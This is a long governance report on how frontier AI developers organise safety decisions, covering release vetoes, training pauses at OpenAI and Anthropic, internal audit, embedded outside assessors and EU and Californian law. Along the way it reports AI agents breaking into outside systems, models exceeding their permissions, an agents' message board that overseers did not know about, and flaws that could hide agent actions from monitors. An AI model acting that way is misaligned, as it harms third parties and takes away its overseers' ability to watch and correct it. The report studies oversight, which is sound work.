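Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be as important as deciding whether to release it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers, even though its policy didn't require one. Who interprets test results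 may matter more when they are this uncertain, because a chief executive who wants to release a model may then be able to do so without overruling anyone, by taking the more optimistic of two reasonable views.

The log also includes a missed deadline. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the limit to six months. The explanation is plausible and the breach was trivial, but a company can also move a deadline that a safety officer is relying on to hold up a release.

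### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators test models for early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model sets off an alert, staff write a response plan, which can include putting development or deployment on hold. "Appropriate" governance bodies must approve the plan, and the framework gives as examples the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a compliance council at Google.

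If the model has reached a dangerous capability level, staff also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The model can be generally released only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses, which matters because an accident like OpenAI's in July can happen before any customer has the model.

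On paper, this gives the councils the power to forbid. But the framework does not specify which council decides in a given case, and the councils it lists are only examples. It also names nobody who can overrule them. Google's chief executive could presumably do so or replace their members, since the councils are internal committees of a company that Google's parent owns. The safety case records the decision, and Google publishes a shorter account of the findings for some models.

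Meta's framework of February 2025 requires development to stop if a model could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes that Meta lists and the company can't reduce the risk. Safety researchers can only advise on whether a model meets these conditions. xAI published numerical limits in August 2025. One condition for deployment was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A fixed limit could give even a junior tester some power to delay a release, but this one is so lenient that it would delay few models.

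| Developer | What safety staff can do | Who can forbid a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advise through the Safety Advisory Group; delay through reviews between stages; pause running work after an alert | Chief executive or designee; the board |
| Anthropic | Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the decision with the chief executive | Management; the board and the Trust when the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
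| Google DeepMind | Prepare the safety case on which release depends | Councils of senior staff |
| Meta | Advise | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI | Test against published limits | No named body |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

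Forlini reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. But OpenAI also stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then built a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each job before letting it resume. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the more secure systems, so the pause didn't delay the research meant to end it any longer than necessary.

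The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designee. Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, told reporters that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She was defending the use of a power to delay research for which she is responsible.

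The dates suggest that OpenAI improvised at least the start of the pause. On 7 August the company disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced the two-week pause and described it as already over. The pause must therefore have begun by about 4 August, before the finding that would have activated the framework's strictest rule. The Hugging Face incident more likely prompted the pause, and the framework has no rule that halts training after an accident.

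Whether OpenAI followed the Critical rule after 6 August depends on how one reads it. The rule requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it confirmed the level, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. However, it wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. On that approach, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 6 August, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

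OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August the company was still rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023. At the end of September, when OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI was therefore adopting practices before it had written the rules for them. That is better than the reverse, but staff who wanted to object in August had no settled text to cite.

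OpenAI gave no figure for how much the pause set back its research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the continuing cost of the extra monitoring directly on to customers, which leaves OpenAI to cover it from its margins.

### Anthropic's paused training environments

After discovering that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, Anthropic disclosed at the end of August 2026 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

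It is unclear who ordered the pause and how much it disrupted training. Such a pause should disrupt training less than stopping a whole run, because the company can keep training on the environments it trusts. But the riskier environments may also be the ones where a model learns its most valuable skills.

The pause almost certainly complied with Anthropic's policy, because the policy allows nearly any pause. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This protects managers who want to pause from the complaint that they are going beyond the rules, but it doesn't help staff who want to pause when managers don't. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to pause, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have forced them to.

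### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do. OpenAI's September halt in training was also in force at the time. In mid-November the company was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back, so the delay had lasted at least seven weeks.

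The decision fits the written procedure better than the August pause does. OpenAI can argue in a Safeguards Report that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, and the framework lists attempts to escape a container as evidence that it does not. If a model exceeded its permissions, this would weaken OpenAI's argument. The Safety Advisory Group could then find the safeguards inadequate, and management could refuse the release.

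Outsiders can't tell whether the group recommended against release first or executives decided before it met. Advice that stopped a flagship product would be much stronger evidence of the group's influence than advice that agreed with a decision already made.

The revenue OpenAI lost that autumn by holding back the new model is also unknown, but the company could keep selling the original Astra, which had been on the market for less than a month. Holding back an upgrade is easier than withdrawing a company's only competitive product, so a procedure that works for an upgrade might fail in the harder case.

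### Would a veto for safety staff help?

In these three cases, we know of no safety officer who stopped an executive who wanted to continue, though this could happen without becoming public. The known pauses are consistent with safety staff having no veto, and critics of vetoes would say that a veto would have made little difference.

A veto is weak when the person who holds it works for the person it restrains. A chief executive who can appoint, promote and dismiss the safety officer can choose someone unlikely to object. An officer who does object may win once and then be replaced when the one-year term ends. Officers who foresee this will save their veto for an extreme case, and the evidence about an AI model may never look extreme enough before an accident. Management can also narrow what the veto covers, for example by exempting models that only employees use. Some American banks had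 a chief risk officer but paid the officer modestly, which suggests that a company can easily create a senior title with little power.

Defenders of executive control argue that whoever makes the decision should also be responsible for the risk. If a safety officer has the final say, a chief executive can use the officer's approval as an excuse after an accident. An officer who can only say yes or no may also be unable to fix a safety problem, whereas the chief executive can delay another project and move 50 engineers to work on it. Under OpenAI's framework, management both accepts the remaining risk and has to provide the resources for reducing it.

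This argument is strongest when the executive has to accept the risk in writing, under their own name, after reading the objections. It's weaker if most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because an executive can take responsibility for a decision without bearing much of the loss. Somebody with power over the chief executive also has to read the signed justification, or it will be no more of a restraint than a memo.

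The two positions are easier to reconcile for a temporary stop than for a permanent ban. Suppose an alarm during a test has a 5 percent chance of being real, stopping the test costs $1 million, and ignoring a real breach costs $100 million. Continuing then has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company should stop, even though 19 out of 20 such stops will be unnecessary. An engineer who is blamed for each unnecessary stop will be tempted to let the test run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule changes this by requiring someone to show that the danger isn't real, instead of requiring the engineer to show that it is.

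Under this rule, if the monitors had classed the alarm as a likely breach of a critical boundary, the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would have had half an hour to show that it was false. It wasn't false, so they should have paused the test. A senior manager could still have restarted the test the next morning, but would have had to do so knowingly.

A developer could apply the same default to releases. The head of safety could stop a launch, and only the chief executive could restart it, with written reasons that go to the board at the same time. Even if the head of safety failed to persuade the chief executive, the dispute would reach the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic goes further when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, because the board and the Trust must approve it before the company proceeds. Taking the final decision away from management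 is sensible here, since a chief executive in a race will nearly always be convinced by the argument that "our competitors will do it anyway".

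## Internal audit and outside assessors

A board can judge a chief executive's reasons for overruling the head of safety only if it knows whether the factual claims in them are true. The executive might write that monitors cover every internal test. Directors who meet a few times a year can't check this, and the engineers who run the monitors would be vouching for their own work. In the three lines model, internal audit checks such claims for the board.

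A safety team builds a monitor, adjusts it and responds to its alerts, while an auditor checks whether it was working when it should have been. The auditor might take a list of 400 evaluations from the past quarter, pick 40 at random and look in the logs for evidence that the monitor was working on each. If it was missing from five, the board would learn that roughly one in eight evaluations had run without it, and could ask managers why.

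### The case for internal audit

People often use "internal audit" for any check a company carries out on itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term only for a separate team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. A developer whose researchers test their own models has an internal audit only in the broader sense.

Schuett argues that frontier developers need the strict kind of internal audit because their mistakes in risk management are hard to notice. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and nobody has a reliable way to measure the risks they create. Auditors could find practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. Without auditors, directors learn about safety mostly from executives, who may not know about a gap themselves, as OpenAI's leaders didn't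 know about the agents' message board.

He also suggests that whistleblowers could contact auditors. An engineer who disagreed with the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue could then have gone to someone whose boss was not in research.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has drawbacks and can fail. Engineers have to stop work to answer questions and find records. Senior managers can also gain too much influence over the auditors. A head of audit who hopes for a promotion has a reason to go easy on the executives who could grant it, even if the board is formally in charge.

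His last caveat, that auditors help only if they can recognise an ineffective practice, may be the most serious for AI developers. An auditor who can't read evaluation code may end up confirming only that somebody signed a form, which is symbolic compliance. People who can read the code are scarce, and research teams want to hire them too.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These links don't show how much the auditors achieve, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett concludes that internal audit may not be sufficient but is an "obvious first step".

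### Four choices in setting up an audit team

A developer that takes this step has to decide what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they report and which secrets they can see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the options for each. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

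| Level | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and filters block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether release decisions, escalation and overrides follow the rules | Slowly | Low | Low |

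Model-level audits examine the source of the danger directly, but users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and a well-behaved model can still have its weights stolen. System-level audits need fewer AI specialists, because much of the work resembles ordinary security auditing. Governance-level audits are cheap, but a company can comply fully with rules that are themselves bad.

In the July incident, a model-level audit would probably have confirmed that the models were good at breaking into computers, which the test was measuring. A system-level audit would have had the best chance of finding that the monitors were not running. In a governance-level audit, the auditors could have asked why senior leaders never heard about the May sighting of the message board. Gomez and colleagues think an audit across all three levels gives the best assurance, at the highest total cost. In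 standard practice, the head of audit proposes the subjects for the coming months and the board approves them, so executives can't prevent a weak area from being audited by leaving it off the list.

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Employees are less likely to leak secrets to competitors but may seem less independent. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can then see the most sensitive material, while the specialists see only what their task requires.

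More frequent audits keep findings current but interrupt safety work more often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A developer releasing at that pace would put out about three models between annual audits. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up, but the safety staff who run the tests would have to spend more time explaining them. The paper recommends different frequencies for different subjects, which fits the table above. A yearly review of who can overrule whom may be enough, whereas an assessment of a model's filters may be out of date before the next model comes out.

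Auditors need access to more than policies and organisation charts, which only describe what should happen. In June 2026, an auditor with only these documents would have learned that OpenAI had monitors and an escalation procedure. Interviews, incident records and system logs could have shown that neither was working as intended. But an auditor who has logs and source code could leak them or have them stolen. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as secure rooms for examining the material and access that expires.

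### Scoring the twelve safety frameworks

By the end of 2025, few developers had promised an internal audit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion and supported it with quotations and reasons.

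Anthropic had the highest total, at 34 percent, and the software company Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion because it described its Responsible Scaling Officer in detail. Cohere, Microsoft and G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role.

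Companies could raise these scores quickly by copying one another. The median score for risk governance, which includes audit and board oversight, was 20 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each governance criterion would score 75 percent. Doing the same for risk analysis would raise the score only from 17 to 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries but still have to invent much of the risk analysis.

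The scores measure written commitments, not practice. A company could score well by promising an audit team it never hired, and would get zero if it had an active team that its framework didn't mention. The scores also depend on the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues took from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. A company that manages risk well in some other way would lose points.

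Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The scores are therefore a better guide to how little the industry had promised by late 2025 than to how the two companies compare now.

### From outside tests to embedded assessors

Developers have relied more on outsiders than on internal auditors, but have mostly asked them narrow questions. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR described its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "informal" pilots without guaranteed access, as quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators still often get limited access to models, little information and little time. Gomez and colleagues say there is little evidence that outsiders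 check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer, with access to its internal models, data and staff. Internal auditors report to the board, whereas embedded assessors usually publish some findings as well, so customers, regulators and investors can read them. Embedded assessors are also employed by another organisation, so they have a job to return to if their work displeases the developer.

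In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

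The terms favoured OpenAI. Its staff escorted the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood Research could not independently reveal that OpenAI had removed anything. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary is short because little was wrong or because OpenAI cut a lot.

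The investigation of the Hugging Face breach that summer had a different weakness: its three investigators had too little time to read all the material. It was supposed to take two days and grew to six, spread over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the investigators had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

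### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded assessors. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, with "employee-like access". Amodei also wanted assessors to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

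Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately asking for strict control over publication on 5 October because they were worried about trade secrets, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

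Anthropic announced its arrangement a week later. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic excluded the architecture because METR also works with other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment requires them. METR's team can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

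METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a considerable improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, because a company that removes too much can expect its assessor to say so publicly.

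In October, METR was the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under this tier. Anthropic says it needs to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That may be reasonable for an evaluator's first month, but readers can't tell whether a report that found no problems was edited before publication.

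Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or end their visit, whereas Anthropic's commitment to METR is voluntary.

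METR also reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. After that review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. It later reviewed two chapters of the August report, in October and November.

In November METR also estimated, from interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded programme. It is therefore weak evidence about how the new terms work, but it suggests that a company without a veto can still keep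 important numbers vague.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would have access to some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms at length:

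- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give them away if they did. For the first stage it gets selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour.
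- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine versions of the model saved during training, records of what the model did and the monitors' alerts, and it chooses its own priorities within that run. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the monitors.
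- **Transluce**, which builds tools for examining AI systems, has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It gets the tests, their results and selected models, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions.
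- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

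If an approved engineer mentions, say, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after establishing it independently, perhaps from logs, or getting OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

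Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors couldn't read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

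Former employees made similar complaints. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly over how they shared information with outsiders. All three thought the new terms would let OpenAI hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen assessors negotiating for small improvements in access before he left, and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three may judge OpenAI harshly because they lost their jobs, but the dismissals could also make current staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

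OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, whose safety measures include independent assessment.

The critics are right that this falls well short of what an employee can see. One advantage of the narrow scope is that six people can plausibly test four specific claims in four months, and readers will be able to see which claims failed. But OpenAI's biggest oversight failures in July concerned things nobody had thought to ask about. An assessor with access to staff messages in late May might have come across the first sighting of the agents' message board, while one studying an agreed training run would have had no reason to look. Apollo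 Research had itself argued in October, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), that embedded assessors need persistent, deep access.

None of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. They mostly examine models and tests, and METR's second assessment would also examine the monitors. This leaves what Gomez and colleagues call the governance level almost uncovered until Transluce's planned work in 2027. Internal auditors could fill the gap without revealing trade secrets to an outsider.

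### When the company chooses its assessor

An assessor who depends on the assessed company has a reason to be lenient. Most obviously, a company that pays for a harsh report may hire someone else next year. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations and relying on donations. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that developers still give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

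An assessor's need for access can create the same pressure as fees. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face breach, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Their candour makes the report more credible than if they had claimed to be free of such pressure. Giving METR more money can't remove the pressure, because the developer would still decide whether METR comes back.

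Assessors can also have closer commercial ties to developers. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. A company that might receive another such offer may not want to embarrass the potential buyer. Anthropic says that its assessors must own no shares in it and must not depend on it financially or operationally. This rule addresses ownership and fees better than it addresses assessors' need for access.

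Developers have gone further with publishing assessors' terms than with any other remedy. If readers know that Apollo can't interview staff freely, they can give less weight to a clean result. But disclosure helps only readers who study the terms, and many people who don't will see a headline saying that an independent assessor found no problems. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for measures beyond disclosure, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

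Financial auditing has stricter rules. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. The act also imposes a cooling-off period, under which a firm can't audit a company whose chief financial officer or other top finance executive worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Otherwise, an auditor could go easy on a future employer.

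AI developers have discussed a restriction that looks similar, but its purpose is to prevent leaks. They may bar assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could make an assessor less independent, because someone with a single client has more to lose by offending it. Apollo Research published norms on conflicts of interest in November 2025, but it is unclear whether any embedded assessors have to wait before taking a job at the developer they assessed. Anthropic requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. This is closer to the financial model, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

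Accreditation would let someone other than the developer decide which assessors are competent. California law provides for AI auditors to register, and Illinois requires audits, but AI assessors do not yet have an established body inspecting their work, as auditors of American listed companies do. Accreditation can exclude incompetent assessors but does less to prevent leniency, because a developer can still choose the most lenient accredited assessor.

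A field experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues suggests that changing who picks the auditor can make audits more accurate. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

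Checking the assessors' work would be harder at a frontier developer than at the factories in Gujarat, because an AI model's willingness to deceive is harder to remeasure than pollution. Assigning assessors randomly and paying them from a central fund would be easier to copy. But the law required the factories to accept an audit, while a developer that volunteers for one can reject any assessor it didn't choose.

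## What laws require of a developer's internal organisation

Accepting an embedded assessor is voluntary, but several governments have now passed laws that developers must obey. Most of these laws regulate what a developer tests, publishes and reports. Fewer affect who does the safety work inside the company. A law can do this by requiring the company to name a responsible person, give safety staff resources, protect their independence, decide whom they report to or submit to an audit. The size of the penalty also matters, because a company can choose to pay a small fine instead of changing how it organises itself.

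### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and the code of practice describes one way to comply with it. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

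In Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies that sign agree to define who is responsible for these risks at every level. The code sets out a model arrangement with four roles:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, who hand parts of it to managers below them.
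- **Support and monitoring** includes carrying out risk assessments. It belongs to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may create the risks.
- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate. It belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or its equivalent behind them and outside help where appropriate.

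The code's four roles resemble the three lines model with a board committee above it. A company that has all four is presumed to have met the measure. A company can also meet it another way, as long as its responsibilities are clear and suit its structure. The ban on combining monitoring with research therefore applies only to signatories that rely on the presumption. Small and mid-sized companies can qualify with less, for example by giving oversight to a single director and having the board assess the arrangements from time to time instead of setting up an audit function.

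OpenAI, which has signed the code, may have trouble meeting the condition. Mia Glaese has run both research and safety since July 2026. She fits the description of a risk owner well, but if she is also the executive who monitors the risks, OpenAI can't rely on the presumption. Giving the monitoring job to her superior wouldn't help, because he is the chief research officer. OpenAI would have to give it to an executive outside research or persuade the Commission that its own arrangement is good enough. The same problem arises when a chief science officer also runs the safety framework, as Jared Kaplan did at Anthropic.

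The code also requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with these responsibilities. These resources are staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and compute, and they must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The code doesn't set amounts, but a signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market, and the report must describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received. It could show an official that a team had, for example, two days and a few hundred chips to test a model that took months to train. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such document to cite when it ran short of compute.

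Including information in the list is sensible, since OpenAI's leaders handled the July outage without knowing about the agents' message board.

The last part of Commitment 8 is a promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one:

- leaders explain the safety framework to staff
- staff can challenge decisions about risk
- incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking
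- anonymous surveys show that staff feel able to raise concerns
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports
- the company reminds staff every year of its whistleblower policy
- nobody retaliates against a person who gives the authorities information about these risks in good faith.

A signatory can choose among these signs, because the code offers them only as examples. The one about incentives partly overlaps with the EU's pay rule for bank control staff, but it is much weaker. A developer that paid its evaluators a bonus for launching on time would be ignoring only one example, and could cite its staff survey instead.

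### How a voluntary code connects to binding law

The AI Act places few binding requirements on a developer's internal organisation. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article doesn't specify who should do this work or whom they should report to. Those details come from the code, which is voluntary.

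Developers nevertheless have good reasons to sign the code. They can use it to demonstrate that they comply with Article 55, whereas a developer that follows neither the code nor a European standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (myctrl.tools, *Article 55.2*). The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but has to design and defend its own way of meeting them.

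A signatory to the code that lets its head of research monitor the risks, with no independent check, has not automatically broken the AI Act. To fine the company, the Commission would have to find that it had intentionally or negligently infringed the act itself, for example through poor risk assessments. Under *Article 101* of the act, the fine can be up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

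The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for its own tests, require measures to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and plans to use the stronger powers where the dialogues aren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, including security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. A developer that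 gives misleading answers can be fined, and if an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An official can check an organisation chart more easily than a claim about compute, but the chart won't show whether the chief risk officer has any influence on decisions.

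By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign in 2025. Meta was still not on the list in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

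### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish frameworks that describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their own safety processes.

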